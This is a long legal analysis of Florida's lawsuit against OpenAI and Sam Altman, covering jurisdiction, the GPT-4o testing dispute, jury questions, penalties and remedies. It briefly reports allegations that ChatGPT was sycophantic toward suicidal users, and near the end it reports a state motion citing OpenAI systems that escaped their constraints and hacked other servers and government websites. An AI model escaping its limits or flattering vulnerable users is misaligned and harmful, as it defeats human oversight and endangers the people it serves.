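Even if OpenAI won completely on Section 230, Florida would still have its claims about the company's own advertising and its collection of children's data. The nuisance count would cover only those matters and design failures that don't depend on particular answers, such as inadequate age checks.

### Federal limits on state AI rules

OpenAI could also argue that federal law preempts Florida's claims, but it has little to rely on apart from Section 230 and possibly the federal children's privacy law. Congress has not enacted a broad ban on state AI regulation, and the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove one from a budget bill.

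President Trump's December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal consumer protection law overrides state rules that require AI systems to alter truthful answers. The order cannot override Florida law, and it fits this case poorly because Florida is relying on general nuisance, negligence and deception laws that apply to every business. It also told officials drafting a national AI law to leave state child-safety laws in place.

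In March 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations that included "Preempting Cumbersome State AI Laws", as Rinkerman notes. The recommendations have no legal force unless Congress acts.

The Constitution may limit Florida's request to stop OpenAI from developing any new model without outside approval. Such an order would control work in California and elsewhere, not just what the company offers Floridians. In National Pork Producers v. Ross (2023), the Supreme Court made it harder to challenge state laws with effects beyond their borders, but that case concerned a rule about meat sold inside California. Florida could defend a rule about the version of ChatGPT sold in Florida in much the same way, but a ban on research in another state would be far more vulnerable to challenge.

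## Can Sam Altman be held personally liable?

Altman can be liable for wrongs he took part in or directed, but not simply for being OpenAI's chief executive. The most serious allegation against him is that he overruled staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. Before a Florida court can decide that allegation, it needs personal jurisdiction, meaning legal power over him, which depends on his ties to the state. Altman lives in California and has a good argument that the court lacks this power. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of a ruling on jurisdiction.

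### Why his lawyers avoided a "general appearance"

A court gains power over an out-of-state defendant who argues the case without objecting to that power, which lawyers call a general appearance. Under Florida's procedural rules, a defendant loses this objection if he leaves it out of his first motion or answer.

Removing the case from state to federal court required the defendants' agreement, so Altman risked taking part in the case before he had objected to being sued in Florida. Tom's Hardware reported that his lawyers reserved the objection in a footnote, which stated that he "is not making a general appearance." The footnote was a precaution, since federal courts generally don't treat removal as a waiver of that objection.

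The court remanded the case because of the type of claim, not Altman's ties to Florida, so he can still object to personal jurisdiction in Highlands County. If he objects on time, he can also oppose the state's request for a temporary injunction without waiving the objection. In Babcock v. Whatmore (1998), the Florida Supreme Court held that a defendant waives the objection by seeking relief inconsistent with it, but not by defending himself.

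### Does Florida's long-arm statute reach him?

A long-arm statute lists the acts that allow a state's courts to hear a case against someone from outside the state. Under Venetian Salami v. Parthenais (1989), the state must show first that the defendant's conduct fits the list in Florida's statute, section 48.193, and then that the Constitution allows the court to hear the case.

The Florida Attorney General's Office cites section 48.193(1)(a) in paragraph 21 and says the defendants have "substantial contacts" with the state. But that part of the statute covers specific acts, and the office doesn't say which one it means. Three are plausible:

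- carrying on a business in Florida
- committing a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence or fraud) in Florida
- injuring someone in Florida through an act elsewhere, if people in the state were using a product the defendant had made or serviced.

These fit the companies much better than Altman, because the business and the product belong to OpenAI. The statute also covers acts a person does through an agent, but here Altman is the agent and OpenAI is the one acting through him.

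The state's best argument for jurisdiction over Altman is probably that he committed a tort in Florida, which a person can do without going there. In Internet Solutions v. Marshall (2010), the Florida Supreme Court held that posting a defamatory statement online counts as committing a tort in Florida if someone there reads it. The state would need something comparable from Altman himself, such as a misleading statement about ChatGPT that reached consumers in Florida.

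### The corporate shield

Florida also has a corporate shield doctrine, under which its courts cannot base personal jurisdiction over a corporate officer on work the officer did for the company outside the state. In the leading case, Doe v. Thompson (1993), the victim of an attack at a Florida convenience store sued the Texas-based chief executive of the company behind 7-Eleven, alleging that he had been negligent about security. The Florida Supreme Court held that he did not have to defend himself in Florida over work he had done in Texas for his employer.

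The court recognised an exception for officers who commit fraud or other intentional misconduct. In Kitroser v. Hurt (2012), a case about a road accident, it also held that the shield does not protect an employee who is negligent while physically in Florida. That holding doesn't help the state, which doesn't allege that Altman did anything while in Florida.

The attorney general therefore needs the exception for intentional misconduct, but the way he organised the counts makes it harder to use. Count IX, for fraud, would have fitted the exception best, but it is the only one of the ten counts that doesn't include Altman. The omission is understandable because Count IX relies on OpenAI's advertising to parents, not on anything Altman said. Without it, the state has to rely mainly on Count III, which alleges that all the defendants knew their statements about ChatGPT were false. Deception under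 FDUTPA doesn't require intent, so a judge would have to decide whether the facts alleged against Altman amount to intentional wrongdoing.

The negligence count clearly falls outside the exception. The gross negligence count comes closer because the state alleges conscious disregard of a great danger, but disregarding a risk is different from intending harm.

### The constitutional test

The Due Process Clause requires that a defendant's own deliberate acts created contacts with the state, that the claims arise from or relate to those contacts, and that hearing the case there would be fair. In Calder v. Jones (1984), the Supreme Court allowed a California court to hear a libel case against a reporter and an editor who worked in Florida, because they had aimed their article at a woman in California. The Court said that being employees did not protect them from being sued there, but that judges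 must assess each defendant's contacts individually.

Altman can distinguish that case easily. He approved a product for the whole world, and OpenAI's millions of users in Florida are the company's contacts with the state rather than his own. Florida could answer that someone who directs the sale of a product in every state should expect to defend it in any of them. But under that reasoning, the head of almost any national company could be sued personally anywhere in the country, a result judges have usually resisted.

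The state alleges in paragraph 28 of its complaint that Altman "actively and personally participated" in the unlawful conduct and "generally controlled" it. A Florida judge will accept these allegations as true at first. But Altman can file a sworn statement denying them, and the state would have to respond with sworn evidence of its own. If the evidence conflicted, the judge would hold a limited hearing on jurisdiction. OpenAI presumably has most of the relevant records, so the state would probably ask for some of them before that hearing.

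Two cofounders of Character Technologies used the same defence in Garcia, the Orlando chatbot case. They argued that they had no connection to Florida and that the court had no reason to disregard the separation between them and the company, according to Mealey's *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit* (2025). The case settled a few months later. New Mexico originally sued Mark Zuckerberg as well as Meta, but he was no longer a defendant when the case went to trial.

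If the court decided that it lacked jurisdiction over Altman, it would dismiss the claims against him without deciding whether he had done anything wrong. Florida would lose a possible source of penalties and damages, but it would not lose much power over ChatGPT. An injunction against OpenAI also binds officers who know about it, so Altman would have to obey one even if he were no longer a defendant.

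The issue could come up in other states. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* reports that Texas has also sued Altman personally, under its consumer protection law. Texas courts would apply their own long-arm statute but the same constitutional test.

### When an officer is liable

If the court does have jurisdiction, Altman's position at OpenAI neither protects him nor makes him liable. In White v. Wal-Mart (2005), a Florida appeals court explained that an employee or officer who commits a tort is responsible for it even if he was doing his job. But the plaintiff has to prove personal fault, and general responsibility for running part of a business isn't enough.

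FDUTPA has a similar rule. In KC Leisure v. Haber (2008), another Florida appeals court held that a plaintiff can sue an individual who was a "direct participant in the improper dealings". The attorney general may prefer the test that federal courts use in Federal Trade Commission cases, which also covers people who knew about a deceptive practice and had the authority to stop it. That test would help the state because Altman, as chief executive, plainly has authority, so the state would mainly have to prove what he knew.

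Several of the general allegations about Altman would not meet the stricter test. In paragraph 15, the state says he directed ChatGPT's "design, development, safety policies, and deployment", which is close to a chief executive's job description. The allegation in paragraph 42 that Altman personally chose which features went into production is more useful, but it doesn't include a specific feature, a date or a source. Evidence that he approved turning memory on by default, for example, would connect him to a design choice that Florida says harmed users.

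The strength of the case against Altman also varies by count. The children's privacy count doesn't describe any decision by him about collecting data from under-13s. Strict product liability normally applies to businesses that make or sell a product, and OpenAI is the business that distributes ChatGPT. The deception count includes at least one statement by Altman, but it is the weak one about "Ph.D. level experts". For public nuisance, the state would have to show that he directed the marketing or testing that allegedly endangered the public.

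Holding an executive personally liable is difficult. In November 2024, the federal judge overseeing the social media cases in California dismissed claims that Mark Zuckerberg was personally responsible for hiding risks to children. She held that his control of the company was not enough without specific facts about his part in the alleged wrong. Florida's allegation about GPT-4o is the kind of specific claim that could lead to a different result for Altman.

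### The dispute over GPT-4o

Florida alleges that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who demanded more time to find out how GPT-4o could harm users. According to paragraphs 163 to 169 of the complaint, the defendants learned in early 2024 that Google planned to release an updated model that spring, and they moved GPT-4o's launch to May 13, the day before Google's. The state says OpenAI therefore spent one week on an evaluation that should have taken months.

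The state supports parts of this account with quotations. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks before a release, reportedly acknowledged that the process had been "squeezed". In its gross negligence count, Florida repeats the main accusation that Altman pushed the launch through without enough safety review.

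If Altman rejected a specific request for more testing, he took part in the decision directly, and the state would not need to rely on his title. But the sentence about overruling staff has no footnote, and the employee's remark that follows it comes from a news article and doesn't mention Altman. The Raine family made nearly the same allegation, in similar words, in their California lawsuit nine months earlier. Florida may have repeated it, in which case the state still needs a witness or a document to support it.

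LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety* makes the accusation sound stronger than it is by combining separate allegations about different models. The article says that OpenAI had warned in documents since 2023 that the model could coach people on committing crimes, but that Altman overruled the safety staff. The warning appeared in OpenAI's public report on GPT-4, while the alleged overruling concerned GPT-4o a year later.

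In July 2024, when The Washington Post reported on the launch of GPT-4o, an OpenAI spokesperson accepted that it had been stressful for employees but said the company "didn't cut corners" on safety. The following month, OpenAI published the model's system card, a safety report that describes testing by more than 100 outside experts from early March until late June.

These accounts may be compatible, since the week Florida describes seems to have been for the preparedness team's tests, while outside experts had been trying early versions for two months. OpenAI can reasonably dispute the suggestion that it tested the model for only a week. But the system card shows that outside testing continued for about six weeks after the public began using GPT-4o, partly because OpenAI had not yet released its new voice features. A general account of the testing also doesn't address the claim that Altman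 refused a request for more time.

A bigger problem for the state is that the preparedness tests measured whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, persuade people to change their views, or act on its own. They weren't designed to find out how it would respond to a suicidal teenager over several months. OpenAI still had no specific test for sycophancy in April 2025, so another month of the 2024 tests might not have caught it. To connect Altman's decision to a death, the state would have to show that the staff he allegedly overruled wanted to look for that kind of harm.

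The link to Florida is also weak. Paragraph 169 names five people who used GPT-4o: Adam Raine, Joshua Enneking, Jesse Van Rootselaar, Sam Nelson and Allan Brooks. Only Enneking was from Florida. The list omits the accused gunman in the Florida State University shooting, the state's most prominent local case. Florida also mentions OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become too supportive, but that concerned an update that came out about two weeks after Raine died.

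### The New Yorker, the board and the Musk trial

Much of the state's account of Altman comes from an April 2026 *New Yorker* article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who interviewed more than 100 people for it. Florida also uses evidence from Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, accused its leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission. Some of this material could help prove that Altman disregarded safety, but much of it concerns only his character.

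| Allegation | Possible use in this case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In December 2022, Altman told the board that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4, and some had not been approved | Shows that he knew about safety reviews and misdescribed them | Concerns an earlier model |
| In 2023, he said OpenAI's lawyers had advised that a model did not need a safety review, and the general counsel was "confused" by this | Suggests a pattern of avoiding reviews | Florida doesn't connect the model to an injury |
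| OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a safety team and gave it 1% to 2% | Shows how the company ranked safety against products | The team studied future AI that might turn against people |
| The board dismissed him in November 2023 for not being candid | Relevant if the lack of candour involved ChatGPT's safety | Mostly concerns his relations with colleagues |
| He predicted that AI might end the world and stockpiled supplies | Shows awareness that AI could be dangerous | Concerns a different danger, years before ChatGPT |
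| Employees at Loopt, his first company, twice tried to remove him, and partners at Y Combinator, a start-up investor he led, asked him to resign | Almost none | Character, and unrelated to ChatGPT |

The two allegations about safety reviews matter most. If Altman twice gave colleagues wrong information about whether a model had passed or needed a review, a jury could more easily believe that he pushed GPT-4o out too quickly. But Florida's evidence code partly restricts that kind of reasoning. A party can use someone's past wrongs to prove knowledge, intent or motive, but not only to show that he is likely to do it again. The state would therefore have to argue that these episodes show Altman understood what the reviews were for and chose to avoid them.

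A judge would probably exclude the stories about Loopt and Y Combinator from a trial because they don't show how ChatGPT affected anyone in Florida. A judge can also exclude relevant evidence if it would mainly make jurors dislike a defendant. The stories might still influence a settlement or public opinion.

### What a jury could hear

Florida can cite a magazine article in a complaint, but it normally can't use the article to prove its case. The article is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true, and the quotations in it are a second layer of hearsay. Florida would need the people quoted to testify, and some of them spoke anonymously. Testimony from any employee who saw Altman refuse more testing would be far more valuable than the article.

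Altman's own blog posts, interviews and testimony are easier to use as evidence, because a party's statements are generally admissible against that party. The state could show jurors his remark at a 2025 TED conference that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by releasing them "while the stakes are relatively low", then argue that the stakes were already high for vulnerable users.

In the Musk case, former board member Tasha McCauley described a "toxic culture of lying" at OpenAI, and Altman's side had the chance to question her. A Florida court might admit her testimony if she were unavailable and Altman had a similar reason to challenge it in the earlier case. His reasons may not be similar enough, since the Musk trial was about OpenAI's nonprofit mission and the Florida case is about harm to users. Former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever wrote that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of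 lying", but acknowledged in his deposition that he knew some of what he had reported only second-hand.

The state will also want to depose Altman. Since 2021, Florida has let senior executives avoid a deposition if they have no unique personal knowledge of the dispute. Altman would struggle to rely on that rule, because few people know as well as he does whether he overruled the safety staff.

### Altman's side

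Altman testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that he is "an honest and trustworthy business person", a statement Florida quotes from Reuters' coverage. He also denied betraying Musk and defended OpenAI's need for a for-profit business. His testimony responds to the attack on his honesty and motives but does not cover how OpenAI tested GPT-4o.

An outside review also gave Altman some support. After he returned as chief executive, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. In March 2024, the company said the firm had found that trust between him and the old board had broken down and that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI said the firm also found that the board had not dismissed him over concerns about product safety or the pace of development. If that is right, the dismissal has little to do with Florida's case. But Florida alleges that the firm never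 wrote a report, so outsiders have only the company's summary. Former board member Helen Toner has also said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety.

OpenAI's public responses to the lawsuit have focused on its safeguards. The statements quoted by LBC and in *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (Waagmeester, 2026) don't address the claim that Altman overruled anyone.

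Altman's public warnings about AI are also part of the dispute. On September 23, 2026, he told the United Nations Security Council that companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that humans will keep control of them. Five days later, Florida quoted the speech in its request for a temporary injunction and challenged him to accept the restrictions if he was serious, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). The request names both Altman and the companies. He can point out that OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models before the state filed it, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. The speech shows that he takes the loss of control over future AI seriously, but it is much weaker evidence that he knew in 2024 that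 GPT-4o could endanger a suicidal user.

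## Would a judge or a jury decide, and what could the court order?

A judge and a jury would probably each decide parts of the case. Jurors would decide whether the defendants owe damages, and probably whether they violated FDUTPA and how many times. The judge would decide on any injunction, and probably whether there is a public nuisance and what the defendants must pay to repair its effects. Florida has demanded a jury without saying which issues it wants jurors to decide, and no Florida appeals court has had to divide a case quite like this one between judge and jury.

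### What the state constitution protects

The right to a jury trial must "remain inviolate" under Article I, section 22 of the Florida Constitution. In 1986, the Florida Supreme Court held that this protects the right in the kinds of case where people had it in 1845, when the state's first constitution took effect (In re Forfeiture of 1978 Chevrolet Van). At that time, courts of law used juries and mostly awarded money, while judges in courts of equity sat without juries and issued injunctions. Florida has since merged the two, so the judge in Highlands County can hear both kinds of claim, but the old division still determines what a jury decides.

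The right to a jury is easiest to establish for damages. Either side can insist on one because negligence and fraud claims come from the courts of law, and product liability claims closely resemble them. A Florida civil jury normally has six members, and their verdict must be unanimous. The jury would also decide on punitive damages if the judge let the state seek them.

The judge just as clearly decides on injunctions. Under section 60.05, the attorney general can sue to "enjoin" a nuisance, and "the court" is to issue the order. The section does not provide for a jury. In Pompano Horse Club v. State (1927), the Florida Supreme Court upheld an injunction against betting at a racetrack in a nuisance suit that a judge had handled alone.

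It is less certain whether a judge or a jury would decide if a nuisance exists. If Florida wanted only an injunction, the judge would almost certainly decide. But in paragraph 307, the Florida Attorney General's Office also asks for money for the economic costs it says the nuisance has imposed on the state. Money for past losses looks like damages, and a jury would have to find that a nuisance exists before awarding damages for it. In paragraph 308, the state asks for money to abate the nuisance, which looks more like an injunction because the money would pay for future repairs.

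Elsewhere, both juries and judges have decided public nuisance cases. Jurors found a public nuisance in Rhode Island's lead paint case and in the Ohio counties' case against pharmacy chains, though the judge set the size of the award in the Ohio case. Judges decided everything in the California lead paint case and in New Mexico's nuisance case against Meta.

It is also unsettled whether a judge or a jury would decide civil penalties. In Tull v. United States (1987), a pollution case, the US Supreme Court held that a defendant has a right to a jury on whether it broke the law, but that the judge can set the penalty. The decision rests on the Seventh Amendment, which doesn't apply in state courts. A Florida judge would probably still find it persuasive, because the Court relied on the same kind of history that matters under Florida's constitution. English courts had treated a suit for a penalty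 as a claim for a debt, which went to a jury. FDUTPA also lets a court waive a penalty if the violator has fully reimbursed consumers, which suggests that legislators expected judges to have some control over the amount.

| Issue | Who would probably decide | Is this settled in Florida? |
|---|---|---|
| Damages for negligence, defective products and fraud | Jury | Yes |
| Whether the defendants willfully violated FDUTPA, and how often | Jury | No |
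| The size of the civil penalties | Judge | No |
| Whether there is a public nuisance | Judge | No, because Florida also wants money for past costs |
| Money to abate the nuisance | Judge | No |
| Injunctions | Judge | Yes |

The jury could still strongly influence the nuisance count, Count X. If the same disputed facts matter to a damages claim and to an injunction, the jury normally decides them first and the judge has to follow its findings. The Florida Supreme Court protected the right to a jury in such a mixed case in Hightower v. Bigoney (1963). Count X relies so heavily on the other nine counts that the judge would have little basis left for finding a nuisance if jurors decided that OpenAI had been neither careless nor deceptive.

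Under Florida's procedural rules, the state can't withdraw its jury demand without the other side's consent. Without that consent, it could get a trial by judge alone only by dropping its claims for damages and probably those for penalties.

### New Mexico v. Meta

New Mexico's case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is the closest model for Florida's. There, the state attorney general brought consumer protection and public nuisance claims in state court, and a jury and a judge decided them separately.

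New Mexico Attorney General Raúl Torrez sued Meta in 2023 after his office created a profile of a 13-year-old girl in an undercover investigation. He said sexual content and messages from predators quickly flooded the account, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026).

A jury in Santa Fe decided the consumer protection claims. On March 24, 2026, it found that Meta had violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act and misled the public about the risks of sexual exploitation and harm to young users' mental health, according to KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026). The jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. Tom's Hardware reported that the jurors counted 75,000 violations and that the state's maximum penalty was $5,000 for each, so they imposed the maximum for every violation.

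Judge Bryan Biedscheid then tried the nuisance claim without a jury. He heard three weeks of testimony on that claim alone, according to Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*. On August 6, he ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay $567 million into a fund for young people's mental health.

Biedscheid found that Meta's platforms were a "significant contributing factor" in the mental health crisis among New Mexico's young people. He also found the harm had spread from the platforms to the rest of the internet and into the real world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026). Florida would need a similar finding to answer the objection that each conversation with ChatGPT is a private matter.

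Of the $567 million, $420 million is for treatment. The rest pays for prevention, screening, referrals and running and evaluating the programme. The order lasts for five years, and Meta must report on its compliance twice a year. Within New Mexico, the company must also:

- limit how much teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram each month
- restrict notifications to minors during certain hours and show them a banner with sources of help
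- tighten its controls on contact between adults and minors
- stop minors from having romantic or sexual exchanges with its AI chatbots
- improve its review of reports of child sexual abuse
- keep improving its estimates of users' ages, and try within two years to build a model that better identifies children under 13
- work with schools or a child safety organisation on a portal for reporting accounts that seem to belong to children under 13.

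Biedscheid granted only some of what Torrez wanted. He refused to order changes to Meta's algorithm, endless scrolling or autoplay videos because of Section 230 and the First Amendment. He also ruled that COPPA prevented him from ordering stricter age verification, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026).

The chatbot order matters most for Florida because it shows a judge using nuisance law to restrict what an AI system may say to minors. But it covers a narrow set of conversations that almost nobody would defend, while Florida objects to a much wider range. Biedscheid's refusal to order changes to the algorithm also suggests that even a sympathetic judge would reject some of the state's requests.

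Meta said it would appeal both the jury's verdict and the nuisance ruling. Torrez expected the appeals to take months or years and said he would ask the judge to make Meta pay in the meantime. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of an appeal ruling or settlement.

In August, Meta settled with 48 states in a deal that Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* put at $18 billion. Only New Mexico and Florida stayed out, so Uthmeier has already shown that he is willing to turn down a national settlement with a technology company.

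A New Mexico trial judge's decision does not bind a Florida court, and an appeals court could still overturn it. It helps Florida mainly by giving the judge in Highlands County an example of how to run such a case in two stages and of a single-state order against an online service.

### How large could the penalties be?

Florida can seek civil penalties only on the four FDUTPA counts. The maximum is $10,000 for each willful violation, twice New Mexico's. In New Mexico, 75,000 violations cost Meta $375 million. The same number in Florida could cost OpenAI up to $750 million. FDUTPA allows up to $15,000 per violation if the victim is at least 60 years old, disabled or in a military family, but has no similar increase for children. Florida has not asked for the higher rate.

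FDUTPA doesn't define what counts as one violation, so the state could propose counting false statements, the people who saw them, children whose data OpenAI collected, or users. The table shows how much difference the choice makes. The numbers of children and users are assumptions, chosen to fit Florida's allegations of "tens of thousands" of users under 13 and "millions" of users in all.

| Basis for the count | Violations | Maximum penalty |
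|---|---|---|
| Each of 26 false statements | 26 | $260,000 |
| Each child under 13 whose data OpenAI collected | 50,000 | $500 million |
| The number the New Mexico jury found | 75,000 | $750 million |
| The number needed to reach $1 billion | 100,000 | $1 billion |
| Each user in Florida | 3 million | $30 billion |

A second New Mexico case against Meta shows how quickly violations can add up. The case concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. In September 2026, a jury found that Meta had willfully lied on 26 occasions and committed more than 43 million violations, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*.

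That is about 1.7 million violations for each lie, close to the number of adults in New Mexico. The state had argued that Meta's public statements deceived everyone in the state, not just Facebook users, so the jury may have counted one violation per adult. Meta objected that the jury had not found that any New Mexican saw the statements or was harmed by them.

On October 28, Judge Francis Mathew set Meta's penalty at $25 billion. He said that state law warranted more than $219 billion, according to Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026), but he cut that by almost nine-tenths, to less than $600 per violation. Meta had argued for a limit of about $3.45 billion and said that a much larger sum would violate its right to due process. It plans to appeal, but the penalty grows by 15% a year until it pays, according to Rio Grande Sun's *NM Judge Orders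 Meta to Pay State $25B* (2026). That adds $3.75 billion in the first year.

If a Florida court counted a single misleading statement by OpenAI as a separate violation for every adult in the state, the maximum penalty would exceed $180 billion. That is about a fifth of the company's value, which Florida says investors put at $850 billion. A judge is unlikely to impose a penalty that large. The Florida Constitution prohibits excessive fines, and OpenAI would make the same due process argument as Meta.

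Federal courts have also combined a very high count with a low penalty for each violation. In United States v. Reader's Digest (1981), a federal appeals court treated each of almost 18 million misleading mailings as a separate violation of an FTC order. The penalty was $1.75 million, or about ten cents per mailing. Federal rulings carry weight under FDUTPA, so the state could cite this decision for how the court counted violations, and OpenAI could cite it for the total penalty.

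Counting violations by the number of children under 13 seems the most defensible approach for Florida. Each child's parents should have received a notice, and OpenAI's records might show roughly how many children there were. Counting every user would be harder to justify, because many never saw the advertisements and came to no harm. The four FDUTPA counts also overlap, and a court might refuse to penalise the same act more than once.

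#### What "willful" means

FDUTPA's definition covers conduct that the defendants should have known was unfair or deceptive, so Florida doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to mislead parents.

The court has to consider when each violation happened, because OpenAI learned more about ChatGPT's risks over time. In August 2025, for example, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A broad promise of safety made after that would be easier to call willful than the same promise made in 2023. The state has four years from a violation to sue under FDUTPA, and ChatGPT was less than four years old when Florida filed its complaint, so the state can sue over violations from any time since the chatbot's release.

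The $10,000 figure is a maximum, so the judge could set a lower penalty for careless violations than for deliberate ones. Evidence that executives knew a claim was false would support a penalty much closer to the maximum.

Civil penalties under FDUTPA go into the state's general funds, so they don't automatically pay for treatment, schools or help for families, which abatement money could fund. In New Mexico, fines for consumer protection violations go to education instead.

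### Could Florida also win damages?

The state also asks for damages, but it has not said how much it has lost. Florida's consumer protection law, FDUTPA, excludes claims for personal injury and death. It normally compensates consumers for the difference in value between what they received and what they should have received, and people who used the free version of ChatGPT paid nothing. Each subscriber could have a small loss. To recover larger sums, Florida would need evidence of its own costs, such as extra spending on mental health care, and proof that ChatGPT caused them.

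Florida's request for treble damages is puzzling. Florida law allows them for some wrongs, such as civil theft, but not under FDUTPA or the ordinary rules on negligence, product liability or nuisance. Punitive damages are possible, though Florida generally limits them to three times the compensatory damages or $500,000, whichever is greater. A small compensatory award would therefore keep the punitive damages fairly small too.

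### What would the orders require?

Florida asks for a permanent injunction against the practices "set forth above" that violate FDUTPA or the nuisance statutes (prayer for relief, item D). A judge could not issue the order in those words, because Florida's rules require an injunction to describe what it forbids in reasonable detail, without referring to the complaint or any other document. The state would have to turn more than 80 pages of accusations into specific instructions, such as checking the ages of new users or turning memory off for minors.

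A judge would also have to decide whether each instruction could apply only in Florida. OpenAI can use internet addresses, phone numbers and billing details to estimate where users are. Some users would disguise their location, but an order could still be useful.

#### Data from children under 13

Item E of the prayer is the most specific request and probably the easiest for a judge to grant if Florida wins Count IV. It closely follows the federal COPPA rules. The FTC accepts several ways of getting a parent's consent, including a signed form, a card payment and a call with trained staff.

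Identifying the children is the difficult part, because OpenAI's age prediction system isn't designed to detect users under 13. The system has even less information about people who use ChatGPT without an account. OpenAI could ask everyone in Florida for their age before their first conversation, stop keeping data from people without accounts, or require proof of age whenever its age prediction was uncertain.

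Biedscheid's ruling suggests a limit on what a Florida court could order. He thought COPPA prevented him from ordering stricter age verification, but he still told Meta to improve its age estimates. A Florida judge might likewise order OpenAI to meet the federal standard and get better at identifying children without requiring everyone to show identification.

The state's list covers only future data collection and does not specifically ask OpenAI to delete what it has already gathered from children. In 2022, the FTC won an order requiring the company behind a weight-loss app for children to delete such data and any algorithms built with it. A Florida court could order OpenAI to delete records about Floridians, but an order to delete a model could not be limited to Florida.

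#### Warnings and safety claims

OpenAI could comply with an order on warnings (item F) by showing them to Florida users when they sign up and again if a conversation turned to self-harm. It could also send parents a plain description of what the parental controls miss. The First Amendment limits which warnings a court can require, so Florida would do best to ask for short factual ones.

An order on safety claims could require OpenAI to have evidence before telling parents that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". The FTC often uses this approach with health products. For ChatGPT, the evidence might be independent tests using accounts that appear to belong to teenagers. This would give OpenAI a reason to test the version it was selling, which would deal with one of Florida's main complaints.

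Advertising is harder to confine to one state. OpenAI can choose who sees an online advertisement, but its website and social media posts reach people in every state. The company might find it simpler to change its claims nationwide. A judge can accept that side effect as long as the order covers only what OpenAI tells people in Florida.

#### Money for abatement

Money is the easiest remedy to keep within the state, because Florida could spend it on treatment, school counsellors or teaching children about chatbots. But a judge may not have the power to order it. Section 60.05 mentions injunctions and legal costs but not a fund. A related section requires judges to make "such orders on proper proof as will abate" a nuisance, which is broad enough to support one. OpenAI would argue that abatement means stopping a nuisance, and that paying for treatment is a form of damages. No Florida appeals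 court appears to have settled this for a company that sells a product.

Florida has not proposed an amount or a plan. New Mexico's fund is a poor guide to what OpenAI might owe, because Biedscheid based the figure on evidence about Meta's platforms and New Mexico's young people. The fund comes to about $270 per resident, a rate that would produce more than $6 billion in Florida. Florida would have to show how many residents need help because of ChatGPT and what that help would cost. None of the studies it cites measures this.

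#### Enforcing an order

Someone would have to check that OpenAI was obeying an injunction. New Mexico asked for an independent monitor as well as changes to Meta's platforms. Twice-yearly reports like those Biedscheid ordered are cheaper, but they rely on the company's own account of its compliance. ChatGPT also changes often, so an order based on how one model behaves could soon be out of date. A judge could instead require a result, such as a minimum score on an agreed safety test, and let OpenAI decide how to achieve it.

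A company can also respond to a state's order by leaving the state. Meta threatened to withdraw from New Mexico, according to *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico* (Moon, 2026). A similar threat from OpenAI would be less believable in Florida, which has about eleven times as many people, but a judge would have to consider what Floridians would lose if the company left.

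OpenAI could probably delay paying a large judgment while it appealed. To do so, it would have to post a bond, which Florida law generally caps at about $50 million per defendant, whatever the size of the judgment. OpenAI would still have to obey any injunction during the appeal unless a court suspended the injunction.

### The request for a temporary injunction

Florida asked for restrictions before any trial. In a motion filed on September 28, it sought a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside safeguards. Florida also wants the court to stop the company from encouraging minors to use ChatGPT, giving the chatbot human attributes and using "tricks" to prolong conversations, FOX 13 reported. The motion adds a new kind of danger to the case, citing incidents in which OpenAI's systems escaped their constraints, hacked into other organisations'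 servers and got into government websites, according to WPTV. Texas made a narrower request when it sued in October, asking that an independent evaluator approve new models before OpenAI releases them to users in Texas, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children*. That requirement would be much easier to confine to one state than a ban on development.

To get a temporary injunction in Florida, a plaintiff must normally show that it is likely to win, that it faces irreparable harm, that money would not be an adequate remedy and that the order would serve the public. A Florida appeals court held in Metropolitan Dade County v. O'Brien (1995) that judges presume irreparable harm when a government is enforcing laws that protect the public, so the state's main task is to show that it will probably win. That will be difficult for the ban on new models, because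 the June complaint is about what ChatGPT does to its users, not about AI agents that break into computers. Florida may have to amend the complaint first. OpenAI said publicly in response that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. By early December, there was no public report of a ruling. Either side could appeal a ruling immediately, which might give a Florida appeals court its first chance to consider whether nuisance law covers a chatbot.
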